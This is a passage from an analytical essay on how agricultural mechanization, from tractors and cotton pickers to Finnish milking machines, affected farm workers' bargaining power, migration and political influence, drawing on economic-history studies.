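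Farmers who bought tractors often bought or rented more land so that the machine would pay for itself. In a study of the Dakotas, 44 percent of tractor buyers did so, adding 139 acres on average. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who considered their tractors profitable had expanded, by an average of 120 acres. Olmstead and Rhode also used state data to estimate each direction of causation separately. They found that larger farms led to more tractors and that tractors led to larger farms, with the second effect smaller but still clear.

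The tractor also freed much land. In 1915 farmers used 79 million acres of cropland to feed the animals on farms and another 14 million to feed those in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres for both. Farmers also converted most of about 80 million acres of horse pasture to cattle pasture. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra output almost certainly pushed down farm prices between the wars and added to the pressure for government farm programs. They did not measure either effect, but the argument is plausible. If it is right, the tractor gave farm owners a strong reason to organize, in addition to weakening hired workers.

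### Cotton pickers and tomato harvesters

Once on sale, cotton harvesting machines spread much faster than tractors had. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Statistical Summary of Charges for Ginning Cotton and Selected Services* shows that machines harvested 23 percent of the main American cotton crop in 1955–56, 43 percent in 1959–60, 51 percent in 1960–61 and 96 percent in 1969–70. These figures include strippers, simpler machines that pull the whole boll off the plant and were common in Texas and Oklahoma. Spindle pickers alone harvested 36 percent of the crop in 1960–61.

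In *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, Heinicke and Grove (2008) measured the speed of mechanization by how long machines took to go from harvesting 10 percent of the cotton crop to harvesting 90 percent. Nationally, this took sixteen years, starting in 1951, compared with an average of 41 years in an earlier survey of 265 technologies. The Southeast started last, in about 1960, and took only nine years. By then engineers had adapted cotton gins to the dirtier machine-picked crop, and growers could copy methods that others had worked out.

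Cotton pickers spread faster than their manufacturer or government experts had expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 pickers in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Government experts thought machines might harvest 10 percent of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but they harvested 25 percent. The forecasters had underestimated how fast cotton yields would rise. National yields rose 74 percent between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, which made the machines a better buy because running one over an acre cost the same however much cotton was on it.

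Earlier forecasts had made the opposite mistake of expecting mechanization too soon. When the inventors John and Mack Rust built a picking machine in 1935, people predicted a revolution in cotton farming. But when a Mississippi plantation finally grew and harvested a crop entirely by machine, Time's *Science* described progress as "much more evolutionary than revolutionary". After years of hearing such predictions, a worker could reasonably have stopped believing them shortly before the cotton picker arrived.

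Heinicke and Grove doubt some historians' view that southern customs caused the delay because planters had built their whole system around cheap labor. Machines reached 10 percent of the crop in the states around the lower Mississippi only two years after they did so in the West, but took another seven years in the Southeast. Customs were similar across the South, so they can't explain why the Southeast took longer. Differences in rainfall, terrain and yields fit better. However, the two gaps are about equal if the starting point is 20 percent, which weakens the argument. Heinicke and Grove also accept that the old labor system may have delayed the machine's invention.

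The share of cotton harvested by machine sometimes rose without reducing the number of pickers. In the West, machines harvested the extra cotton that growers planted up to 1953, while hand pickers harvested about as much as before. Most of the displacement in the South came after 1959, when the amount of cotton picked by hand fell relative to total production.

Tomato harvesters spread faster still. Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* counts 25 machines in 1961, which picked half a percent of the crop, and about 1,000 in 1967, which picked 80 percent. The machines' share rose from 20 percent to 70 percent between 1965 and 1966 alone. De la Peña (2013) gives slightly different numbers, with about 60 machines in 1963 and more than 1,450 in 1968, when they picked 95 percent of California's industrial tomatoes.

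A tomato harvester had to do only one job on one crop, whereas a tractor had to plow, plant, weed and haul on many kinds of farm before it could replace a team of horses. But the share of the tomato crop picked by machine overstates how much work disappeared. According to Choices (2012), each early harvester carried twelve sorters and cut harvest labor per ton by 60 percent. With those early models, growers would still have needed more than two fifths of their previous harvest labor when machines were picking 95 percent of the crop.

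### From machine counts to leverage

A group's leverage may depend on the last task that machines can't do, and general measures of mechanization can fail to show this. In 1950 tractors supplied 72 percent of farm horsepower in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. But machines did not pick a tenth of Mississippi's cotton until 1953, or of Alabama's until 1961, so planters in both states still needed large numbers of people every fall. Alabama's machine-picked share then rose from 10 to 90 percent in nine years. The pickers' leverage at harvest may have lasted through decades of steady mechanization and then disappeared quickly.

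It could also have disappeared before the machines arrived, because a picking machine caps wages as soon as it is on sale. If workers accepted the lower wage, a planter might never buy a machine, and the census would record no change on that farm.

Farm owners needed fewer hired hands but became more dependent on manufacturers and oil companies. Farmers had once raised their own horses and feed, but by 1958 the four largest tractor companies accounted for 72 percent of the industry's shipments. Olmstead and Rhode think people have exaggerated this loss of independence, because tractors, including fuel and repairs, took only about 6 percent of farmers' spending in 1955. That seems a fair reply about cost, but it is weaker evidence of what a farmer could do if his supplier raised prices in the middle of planting.

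None of these figures measures political influence. The census counts a tractor in Iowa, where hired men could usually vote, the same way as one in Mississippi, where Black sharecroppers could not.

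## Natural experiments on farm jobs, wages and migration

Between 1949 and 1964, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by about 9 percent a year in the twelve states where growers mostly used spindle-type picking machines. Counts of workers and machines can't show whether the machines pushed workers out or replaced people who were already leaving. The difference matters for workers' bargaining power. Workers who lose their jobs to a machine can no longer put pressure on the grower by withholding their labor. If they leave for better jobs in factories instead, the grower is mechanizing in response to their choice.

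People who lived through mechanization disagreed about whether it displaced workers. Planters in the Mississippi Delta told researchers in the early 1950s that machines had not displaced anyone on their land. A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, remembered machines picking more of the crop every year from 1950, until people picked only the ends of the rows. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) reports both accounts. It also reports that in 1950, between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought machines in case they ran short of labor, but kept using hand pickers. Those pickers kept their jobs, but a strike would have harmed the growers much less than before they bought the machines.

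### Push or pull in the cotton fields

Better jobs elsewhere raise pickers' pay by reducing the supply of workers, while cheaper machines lower it by reducing demand for them. Both can happen at once, so economists try to estimate how much supply and demand each changed.

Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. A 1981 draft with the same title, covering 1949 to 1964, attributed the whole decline to outside wages. In that version, higher cotton yields raised growers' demand for pickers enough to offset the effects of cheaper machines and lower cotton prices.

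The fall in pickers' pay is a problem for this view. After inflation, growers paid 31 percent less per hundred pounds in 1964 than in 1949. Peterson and Kislev argued in the draft that workers care about pay per hour, and that pickers could pick more in an hour because each plant held more cotton and they spent less time dragging the bag down the row. Hourly farm wages in the cotton states did rise a little between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, from 89 to 98 cents in 1969 prices. But Peterson and Kislev had no data on pickers' own hourly earnings, and assumed that these matched the pay of other hired hands.

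Grove and Heinicke used better data for the same twelve states and years. They counted what growers spent on meals, housing, transport and recruiting as well as wages. To measure what pickers could earn elsewhere, they used the factory pay an unskilled worker could expect, averaging the home state with the state where most of its migrants went. The table shows how much of the yearly decline in hand picking they attribute to each factor in three versions of their model. A negative number means the factor slowed the decline.

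| Factor | Yields affect growers and workers | Yields affect workers only | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machine picking | 47% | 10% | 56% |
| Lower cotton prices | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| Better pay outside farming | 4% | 26% | −7% |
| Higher cotton yields | −24% | −27% | −39% |

The middle column is the main weakness. Peterson and Kislev's published model let yields affect only workers' willingness to pick, and when Grove and Heinicke made the same assumption, machines went from the largest cause to a minor one. Grove and Heinicke have the better argument, since a grower with more cotton on each acre needs more picking. But this assumption can't explain the whole dispute, because Peterson and Kislev's 1981 draft also let yields raise growers' demand for pickers and still found that machines hardly mattered.

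The deeper disagreement is about how strongly growers and workers respond to pay. If a 1 percent rise in pay makes growers want *d* percent less picking and workers offer *s* percent more, then a *D* percent fall in demand and an *S* percent fall in supply together reduce hand picking by (*sD* + *dS*) / (*s* + *d*) percent. The draft puts *d* at 11.1 and *s* at 4.74, so 70 percent of any fall in supply turns into less picking, but only 30 percent of any fall in demand does. In Grove and Heinicke's main version, *d* is 0.03 and *s* is 0.19, so the shares are roughly 13 percent for supply and 87 percent for demand.

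Neither pair of numbers is very believable. An 11 percent cut in picking is a huge reaction to a 1 percent raise, and Grove and Heinicke's figures imply that cheaper machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30 percent a year. Their direct estimate is more useful because it relates hand picking to machine costs without needing *d* or *s*. But it is weak on outside wages. It implies that higher factory pay slightly increased hand picking, probably because factory pay and cotton yields tended to be high in the same places.

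There is good evidence that machines displaced many pickers in the 1950s, but poor evidence on how many would have left anyway. Heinicke and Grove later estimated the South and the West separately and again found that machines mattered more than outside pay. Cheaper machine picking accounted for 41 percent of the decline in the South and 31 percent in the West, while better pay elsewhere accounted for about 11 and 8 percent.

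During the Second World War, however, farm pay doubled when hardly any grower could buy a picking machine. Grove and Heinicke accept that Peterson and Kislev's explanation may suit the 1940s better, and the historian Gavin Wright likewise described a decade in which workers were pulled off farms followed by one in which they were pushed off. Many pickers therefore had bargaining power during the war and lost it within about fifteen years.

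Some of that loss came from a federal program called the Soil Bank rather than from machines. From 1956 to 1958, and again in 1964, it paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the cotton acreage planted in 1956. Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand picking fell by at least an extra 14 percent in the program's years, but they had no record of the acres diverted in each state and could only compare those years with others. The effect was mostly in the South. In 1958, growers in Georgia planted only 43 percent of the cotton acreage the government allowed them, while those in California planted 92 percent.

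Pickers who lost harvest work also didn't always move away. Some stayed nearby without work or drifted into small towns. In a separate study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical cotton picker alone.

### A flood that drove workers away before the machines came

In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) uses the flood to study how planters responded when workers left for reasons unrelated to machines.

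Planters tried hard to stop Black workers from leaving. The Red Cross set up camps that held 45 percent of the Black population from the flooded parts of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, but powerful local planters effectively ran them. They forced Black refugees to work on levees and farms, and guards beat people who tried to get out. A planter who wanted his workers back could ask the Red Cross to issue them passes. Planters badly needed these workers, but they responded more with coercion than with better terms. The abuse also destroyed any trust in planters' promises of protection, and once families were away from home, it was easier for them to move on to Chicago.

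Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970, matching flooded counties with others in the same state that had looked similar before the 1927 flood. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover. They also traced individuals from one census to the next and found that Black residents of flooded counties were 17.8 percentage points more likely to have left their state by 1930, while white residents were not significantly more likely to have left.

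Mechanization followed slowly. The value of farm equipment in flooded counties was back to normal by 1930 and well above that in other counties by 1940, and the gap kept growing in later decades. If planters had simply replaced machinery that the flood ruined, the gap should have been widest at the start and then closed. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other big southern rivers that had no comparable flood, and found no similar loss of Black population or sharp rise in investment.

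This is persuasive evidence that labor shortages can cause mechanization. It is weaker on whether the shortage helped those who stayed, because there are no county wage records. The value of crops per resident rose, which is consistent with higher wages, but white newcomers replaced many of the people who left, and total population hardly changed. The later results are harder to interpret because other events, such as the Second World War, affected some counties more than others.

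Land values in the flooded counties rose little, if at all, in the first years after planters had to turn to machines. They should have risen more if machines had already been a better way to farm and planters had avoided them only out of habit. Planters seem to have preferred cheap labor because it was profitable, and they lost some of that profit when workers left. They could mechanize the plowing, but no cotton picker was on sale yet, so they still had to find people for the harvest.

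### Crop payments and tenants in the 1930s

Planters in the flooded counties bought much of their new equipment during the New Deal, which also changed how much tenants were worth to them. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 (AAA), the government paid landowners to grow less cotton, and by 1935 the contracts covered 94 percent of eligible cotton acreage. Hornbeck and Naidu, citing Whatley and later work by Depew, Fishback and Rhode, note that New Deal programs may have displaced tenants and so given planters more day labor to hire for the harvest. That would have made it easier to bring in tractors. Their own results hold when they adjust for county New Deal spending.

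Historians disagree about why tenants lost out. Whatley argued that the payment rules encouraged landowners to switch from share tenants to wage hands. The economist Lee Alston doubted that landowners needed to switch, because they could tell tenants to sign over their payments or take a smaller share of the crop, and few tenants could refuse during the Depression. On a group of plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas, between 1930 and 1937, croppers mostly stayed croppers, tenants slipped to cropper status, and some wage workers moved up. This supports Alston, but the evidence comes from only one county.

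On either account, landowners got most of the money. Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, describe earlier county studies in which AAA payments had almost no effect on local retail sales and coincided with people moving away. Their own estimates suggest that the payments encouraged farmers to buy tractors, though the evidence is stronger that farm loans, relief and public works did so. The payments a county received depended on what it grew and how many farmers signed up, and statistical corrections for these differences are never perfect. If Alston is right, many tenants lost bargaining power but stayed on the farm, so a count of evictions would miss them.

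### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American growers hire Mexican men, known as braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. At its height the program brought in almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy said it was hurting the wages and employment of American farmworkers, and the government ended the program on December 31, 1964. If scarcity gives workers bargaining power, wages should then have risen most in the states that had relied on braceros.

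To test this, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used records from government archives to work out how many braceros each state had employed. They then compared changes in wages and jobs across 46 states according to the braceros' share of seasonal farm labor in 1955. That share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas.

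Real farm wages rose no faster in those states than in states with only a few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. If growers adopted no new kinds of machines or crops, economic theory predicts that wages in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal workers would rise by about 12 percent, or by 3 percent if growers could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. Clemens and colleagues estimate a fall of about 2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from no change, and can rule out both predictions. The number of American seasonal workers did not measurably increase either.

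Growers adapted to the loss of the braceros by mechanizing or producing less. The tomato harvester had been available since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers bought it until the braceros left, and then nearly all of them did within a few years. Ohio's tomato growers, who had almost never employed braceros, did not make the same switch. Among six crops that had no good machine, including asparagus, strawberries and lettuce, output fell substantially and stayed down in five.

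Clemens and colleagues explain the flat wages with a model in which growers can choose between two methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 fields, and that each needs ten workers by hand or two with a machine. With 600 workers, growers can farm 50 fields by hand and 50 by machine. If 200 workers leave, growers switch 25 more fields to machines, and the remaining 400 workers are enough for 25 fields by hand and 75 by machine. Each field still farmed by hand has ten workers who produce as much as before, so growers have no reason to pay them more. Wages can rise only after the last field has switched. If there is no machine, wages can rise until growers do better by planting something else.

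Scarcity therefore does little to help workers when employers have a cheap alternative, even one that most of them have not yet used. Tomato growers could buy a machine that was already on sale, and strawberry growers could switch to a different crop. The Delta planters of 1927 had no such alternative at harvest time, which is probably why they tried so hard to keep people from leaving.

The study's statewide average could hide a raise for some workers, such as lettuce cutters. The evidence on machines and crops shows that growers adapted, but it doesn't prove that this is why wages stayed flat. Officials recorded more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 as having returned home, and arrests at the border did not jump, which is evidence against growers having hired unauthorized Mexican workers instead. Growers are also unlikely to have let the program lapse because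 they had already mechanized, since members of Congress from the states that used it most supported it to the end.

### When leaving made up for it

A 50-year-old cotton picker presumably had less to gain from leaving the South than a 20-year-old. Those who left tended to have the best earning prospects, and even they rarely went straight from a farm to a factory. Many of those who stayed were poor, and parts of the old cotton belt remain among the poorest places in rural America.

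People who stayed benefited modestly from the departures. Heinicke and Grove estimate that without better jobs drawing workers away, picking pay in the South would have fallen by about 2 percent a year more than it did. After the braceros went home, by contrast, farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on them than in other states.

Timing also made a large difference. In 1943, a family working for a Mississippi planter could find work elsewhere, and the planter could not replace them with a machine, so they could get better terms or leave. By 1960, jobs in northern cities still attracted families, but those who wanted to stay could no longer bargain much by threatening to go. Leaving could make up for that loss only if the family found work after moving, and they had to pay for the move themselves. The federal government had helped fund the research that mechanized cotton,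 but proposals to retrain displaced farmworkers or help them relocate never became law.

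## Local studies of protest, voting and office-holding

Cotton pickers who lost their harvest work mostly moved away or got by on less. English farm laborers had reacted violently to an earlier machine, the thresher. Threshing by hand with a flail was their main winter job and supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten. In the Swing Riots, which began in August 1830, laborers broke machines, set fires, looted and attacked local authorities.

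Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of revolution pushed Parliament toward the Reform Act of 1832. Economists have since used local records to test whether threshing machines caused the Swing riots of 1830 and whether the riots helped bring about reform.

### Threshing machines and riots

The riots involved more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and in the second half of 1830 alone rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Historians had long blamed the machines, along with a poor harvest, the strain on poor relief, and the enclosure of common land where laborers used to keep animals.

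*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes to measure the part threshing machines played in the riots. They found the machines in Board of Agriculture surveys and in 60 regional newspapers, where many of the notices that mentioned one advertised farms for sale or lease. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without.

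That gap could overstate or understate the machines' effect, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying one, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and they also had fewer riots in 1830. Before 1830, the amount of clay made no difference to unrest. It was also only weakly related to population density, occupations or, where records survive, spending on poor relief.

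The size of the effect is less certain. In a simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots. The soil method gives more than six, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3, probably because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the soil estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still a large effect. The soil method also can't easily separate the effect of machines from that of anything else that hit wheat-growing parishes in 1830, such as the bad harvest.

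Machines were less strongly linked to riots where laborers could more easily find work elsewhere. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers, and the link was only a third as strong in the nearer half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These are simple comparisons, because the soil method becomes too imprecise in half the sample. But they fit the cotton evidence, where machines did less harm to people with good alternatives.

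The laborers may also have slowed mechanization. According to an earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, farmers in areas hit by riots were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterward, and inventors there took out fewer patents. If so, laborers used violence to win a delay that they could no longer win by refusing to work. This result deserves less weight than the rest because the published article leaves it out.

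### From riots to reform

Britain held one general election from July to September 1830, before most of the riots, and another from April to June 1831, after them. Between the elections, the House of Commons passed the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey, the prime minister, wanted a safer majority and asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The Whigs and the few Radicals backed the bill and nearly all Tories opposed it, so the 1831 election was close to a referendum on reform.

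Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared the share of seats that Whigs and Radicals won in each constituency in 1831, controlling for their share in 1830. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further toward these reformers. In the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain.

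Other methods gave estimated effects two to five times as large. In one, Aidt and Franck used travel time by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, because rioting spread outward along the roads. The top of that range is probably too high, since it implies that reformers would have lost ground in 1831 without the riots. Places close to Sevenoaks are also fairly close to London, so news from the capital could have influenced voters there too. Reassuringly, the riots do not predict how constituencies voted in 1830, as they should if laborers had simply rioted in places that already leaned toward reform.

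Members had motives besides fear. Aidt and Franck's later study of the one-vote majority in the Commons, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

Farm laborers helped to change national politics but gained nothing directly from the Act, which gave political influence to other people, including some of their employers. The electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In the towns, the new voters were householders with property worth at least £10 a year. In the counties, they were tenants paying at least £50 a year in rent, including many of the farmers whose machines the laborers had smashed. The Whigs had wanted to give the vote to property owners long before the riots,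 and it was a Whig government that suppressed the rioters, with quiet support from the Tories.

### Three reasons why votes change

Riots are fairly easy to interpret, because rioters are plainly angry about something. A shift in votes is more ambiguous, because it can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a county has 600 laborers who vote for the left and 400 farm owners who vote for the right. If 300 laborers leave after the owners buy machines, the right's share rises from 40 to 57 percent.

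The same shift could happen without anyone leaving if enough laborers came to prefer the right. In either case, the party share alone doesn't show whether the county's wishes now matter more or less to the government. That also depends on factors such as how many seats the county has, who pays for campaigns and who holds office. For example, if the county keeps all its seats after shrinking to 700 voters, each remaining vote carries more weight than before. Studies of farm technology and elections often measure the party share and then draw conclusions about power, so it helps to ask whether each study found a change in what people wanted, who was left to vote, or how much influence they had.

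### Irrigation and Republican votes on the Great Plains

The Great Plains, the dry grassland from Texas to Montana, elected many left-wing Populists in the 1890s and supported both major parties at various times before the Second World War. Most of its states are now firmly Republican. In *Explaining Rural Conservatism*, Dasgupta and Ramirez (2024) trace part of this change to irrigation.

The Ogallala Aquifer holds groundwater under about 174,000 square miles of eight Plains states. Windmills could lift enough water for a house and some livestock, but not for a field. After the war, farmers began to use petroleum-powered pumps, and then center-pivot systems, in which a long arm of sprinklers turns around a well. Irrigated feed corn attracted cattle feedlots, and the feedlots attracted meatpacking plants. Farmers a few miles beyond the edge of the aquifer had the same weather and state government,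 but much less water.

This makes a difference-in-differences comparison possible. Suppose the Republican share rises from 50 to 68 percent in a county above the aquifer and from 50 to 58 percent in a nearby county outside it. The 8-point rise outside the aquifer is an estimate of how much the share would have risen anyway, so the method attributes only the remaining 10 of the 18 points to irrigation. This assumes that both counties would have moved by the same amount without the pumps.

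Dasgupta and Ramirez applied this to county results from 1920–1940 and 1980–2000, comparing only counties in the same state. Among counties within 200 kilometers of the aquifer's edge, the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote rose 9.7 percentage points more in counties entirely above the aquifer than in those with no part above it. The difference was 7.8 points in Senate elections and 6.4 points in elections for governor. The presidential difference falls to 7.2 points within 100 kilometers of the edge, and to 5.5 points after also adjusting for factors such as drought, soil erosion and New Deal spending. Some of this drop may be because irrigation also affected neighboring counties, which would hide part of its effect.

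To check that the aquifer determined who irrigated, the study used an image-recognition program trained to count circular irrigated fields in satellite photographs. It also used the farm census, which shows that the irrigated share of farmland rose about 14 percentage points more above the aquifer than elsewhere.

The timing fits less well. The table compares counties entirely above the aquifer with counties in the same state that are outside it but within 100 kilometers of its edge.

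| Decade | Difference in Republican presidential vote (points) | Difference in share of farmland irrigated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| 1930s | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1940s | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 1950s | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 1960s | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| 1970s | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| 1980s | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| 1990s | 10.1 | 15.9 |

Dasgupta and Ramirez write that they found no detectable difference in voting before the war, but their estimates for the 1920s show one in presidential elections near the edge. The Republican gain by the 1990s is 10.7 points when measured from the 1930s, but 6.9 when measured from the 1920s. Part of the gain since the 1930s may be farmers returning to the Republicans after supporting Roosevelt during the Depression.

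The irrigated counties' lead in irrigation also stopped growing in the 1970s, while their Republican advantage more than doubled between then and the 1990s. Irrigation could still have been the original cause if politics took a generation to adjust, or if the feedlots and packing plants mattered more than the water. The Republican Party also took a harder line against regulation in the 1980s, which may have appealed more to irrigated counties. In any of these cases, pumps alone would not have produced the shift.

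### Did big farm businesses gain power?

Dasgupta and Ramirez argue that irrigation favored large, expensive farms, pushed out small ones and made whole communities dependent on agribusiness. Farm owners then had more reason to oppose taxes and regulation, and their neighbors came to see the industry's interests as their own.

Their figures support the part about money. In the 1990s, farms above the aquifer each had about $71,000 more in machinery (in 2016 dollars) than farms outside it, compared with a gap of about $9,000 in the 1930s. They also each had about 120 more cattle and pigs, though there had been no clear difference before.

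The evidence that irrigation pushed out small farms is much weaker. In the 1930s, counties above the aquifer had about 1.1 fewer farms per 1,000 acres than nearby counties outside it, but by the 1990s the gap had shrunk to 0.2. Farms disappeared in both places, but irrigated counties seem to have kept more of theirs. The share of the workforce employed in farming was about 5 points higher above the aquifer in the 1930s and 5 to 6 points higher later. The later gap matters more because farm employment across the Plains had fallen from 51 percent of the workforce to 13 percent.

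None of these figures measures power directly. The best evidence about power comes from Haskell County in southwestern Kansas, which sociologists visited in 1940, 1965 and 1993. In 1940 they found no clear political elite, and residents broadly agreed that federal farm payments had saved the county. One man said that without the program "none of us would be here now". By 1965, residents asked to name their leaders listed eight or nine people, all from big farming families, most of whom had held office. Farmers now credited their success to their own efforts and wanted the government to remove its controls. These studies describe big farmers gaining local influence, but they cover only one county, with no unirrigated county for comparison.

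Surveys from 2006 to 2020 show that the difference in opinion extends beyond farm owners. Among people living near the aquifer's edge, those above it were about 8 points more likely than those outside it to favor cutting welfare. They were also about 10 points more likely to oppose stronger enforcement of clean air and water laws if it meant losing jobs, although that estimate is imprecise. No comparable surveys exist from before the pumps arrived, so the gap could reflect people changing their views or people with different views moving in and out. Dasgupta and Ramirez acknowledge they have not established how conservative views spread from farm owners to everyone else.

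Dasgupta and Ramirez tested several rival explanations. Church membership did not rise significantly more above the aquifer, and the white share of the population, if anything, fell slightly. Those counties did not become more rural either, as a somewhat larger share of their people came to live in towns. A change in who voted is harder to rule out. Many of the new workers were seasonal or Latino and had few political rights, so a county could gain packing-plant workers without gaining many voters. Dasgupta and Ramirez suggest using voter files to study this.

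Irrigation most likely changed what many voters wanted, and perhaps how much large farmers counted in local politics. This is little evidence of workers losing leverage to a machine, because irrigation mainly made land more productive and brought in new industries that needed labor. Demand for their labor did not give those workers much bargaining power. Packing companies had moved to small towns partly to cut labor costs, and seven of the ten Plains states passed right-to-work laws, which weaken unions, between the 1950s and the 1990s.

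### New seeds and farmers' parties in India

Aditya Dasgupta argues in *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018) that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the mid-1960s, helped farmers' parties in India end the long dominance of the governing Congress Party. He compared districts that suited the new seeds with districts that did not, before and after the seeds arrived. In his account, the seeds gave farmers both the means and a stronger reason to seek political representation.

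This comes closer than the Plains study to showing a group gaining influence, because farmers who had been politically marginal gained their own parties. But seeds resemble tractors even less than irrigation does, because they raise yields per acre without replacing farm workers. The farmers who benefited also had crops to sell, so the result does not show that landless laborers gained anything.

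### Land consolidation in France

French land reform is a closer match, because officials carried it out partly so that farmers could use tractors. Many farms consisted of small scattered plots, which the reforms regrouped into larger fields. France consolidated more than half of its farmland between 1942 and 2008, according to CASD's *The role of rememberment in the structural mutation of French agriculture*, a project description from a French research data center. The number of tractors rose from 0.3 million in 1955 to 1.3 million in 1997, while farmers fell from 27 to 4 percent of the workforce.

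Loumeau (2022), in *Land Consolidation Reforms*, compared neighboring areas where the reforms had caused a sharp difference in farm mechanization. In the long run, more mechanization led to 9.5 percent more people, 15 percent more jobs and 0.5 percent higher incomes. It also raised the far right's vote share by "+6.1%", though the abstract doesn't specify whether this means percent or percentage points.

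The 6.1 percent figure could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the far right would otherwise have won 15 percent of the vote, the first would take it to 15.9 percent and the second to 21.1 percent. The first reading is more natural, because the figures for population, jobs and income in the same sentence are all percentage changes. But researchers often report changes in vote share in points, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

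On either reading, the far right gained in places that were growing, which is evidence against the view that machines change politics only by making people poorer. Loumeau's explanation is that mechanization also brought in immigrants and weakened the family farm as a way of organizing rural life. Immigration makes the result harder to interpret, because established residents may have voted for the far right in reaction to newcomers, or the newcomers who could vote may have already had different politics. Consolidation also changed which fields people farmed and who their neighbors were, which could have caused resentment even without mechanization. The larger far-right vote also doesn't show whether the government gave these people more attention.

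### Milking machines and women's council seats in Finland

A council seat is better evidence of influence than a party's share of the vote. Finnish women could vote and stand in local elections from the end of the 1910s, but they held fewer than 10 percent of council seats until the 1950s. Their share doubled between then and the 1970s, without quotas.

In those years Finnish farmers were buying milking machines. The country had about 4,100 of them in 1950 and more than 80,000 in 1969. Hand milking was women's work and took half the time spent keeping cattle. The machines cut milking time by more than half, and men began to do the milking, though many had considered hand milking beneath them.

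Forslund, Meriläinen and Zipfel (2026), in *Engines of Empowerment*, asked whether this helped women win office. A simple correlation could mislead, because councils that already had more women might have encouraged farmers to buy the machines. The researchers therefore took municipalities that had specialized in cattle long before the machines existed, and compared how women's seats changed there and elsewhere as the machines became widely available.

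One extra machine per 1,000 residents raised women's share of seats by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one more woman on a council for every 40 machines per 1,000 residents. In a draft from January 2026, four months earlier, Forslund and colleagues had put the effect at about 0.3 points, or one woman for every 16 machines. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but its size clearly depends on how they set up the analysis. In the January draft they also calculated, from a simpler comparison, that the machines accounted for about a tenth of the rise in women's representation in rural Finland between 1950 and 1972, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

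Forslund and colleagues' main explanation is that milking machines gave women more free time. Finnish councilors kept their ordinary jobs and did council work in their free time, and a woman who had to milk every morning and evening had little of it. To check this, they used candidate lists from 1956, 1960 and 1972 for the Agrarian League, the largest non-socialist party in the countryside. Where more farms had milking machines, farmers' wives made up a larger share of the candidates, while the share of women in general did not change comparably. This is good evidence for the explanation, because wives on dairy farms were the women whose time the machines had freed. Women's gains in seats also came mostly in the non-socialist parties, and not at the expense of socialist women.

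It probably also helped that more rural women were taking paid jobs off the farm, farms were becoming larger, and local governments had more money to spend. Cattle-farming areas might also have been modernizing faster in other ways, although Forslund and colleagues report that neither electrification nor the upheavals after the war explain the result. Some farmers bought machines because they could no longer find young women to hire as milkmaids, so the women's departure was partly a cause of mechanization as well as a result.

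The farmer's wife gained from the machine because her household owned it. She kept her home and her share of the farm's income, and she got back some of her day, which she could spend on politics. A hired milkmaid lost her job and could end up leaving the district, as many young women did in the dairy districts of neighboring Norway when they moved to the cities.

These councils ran schools, health care and child care, so their members shared real power, though a seat did not guarantee that a councilor got her way. In the January draft, Forslund and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that municipalities with more milking machines later spent modestly more on education and social care. The new councilors may have brought this about, or richer municipalities may simply have had more to spend.

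## Comparisons between countries

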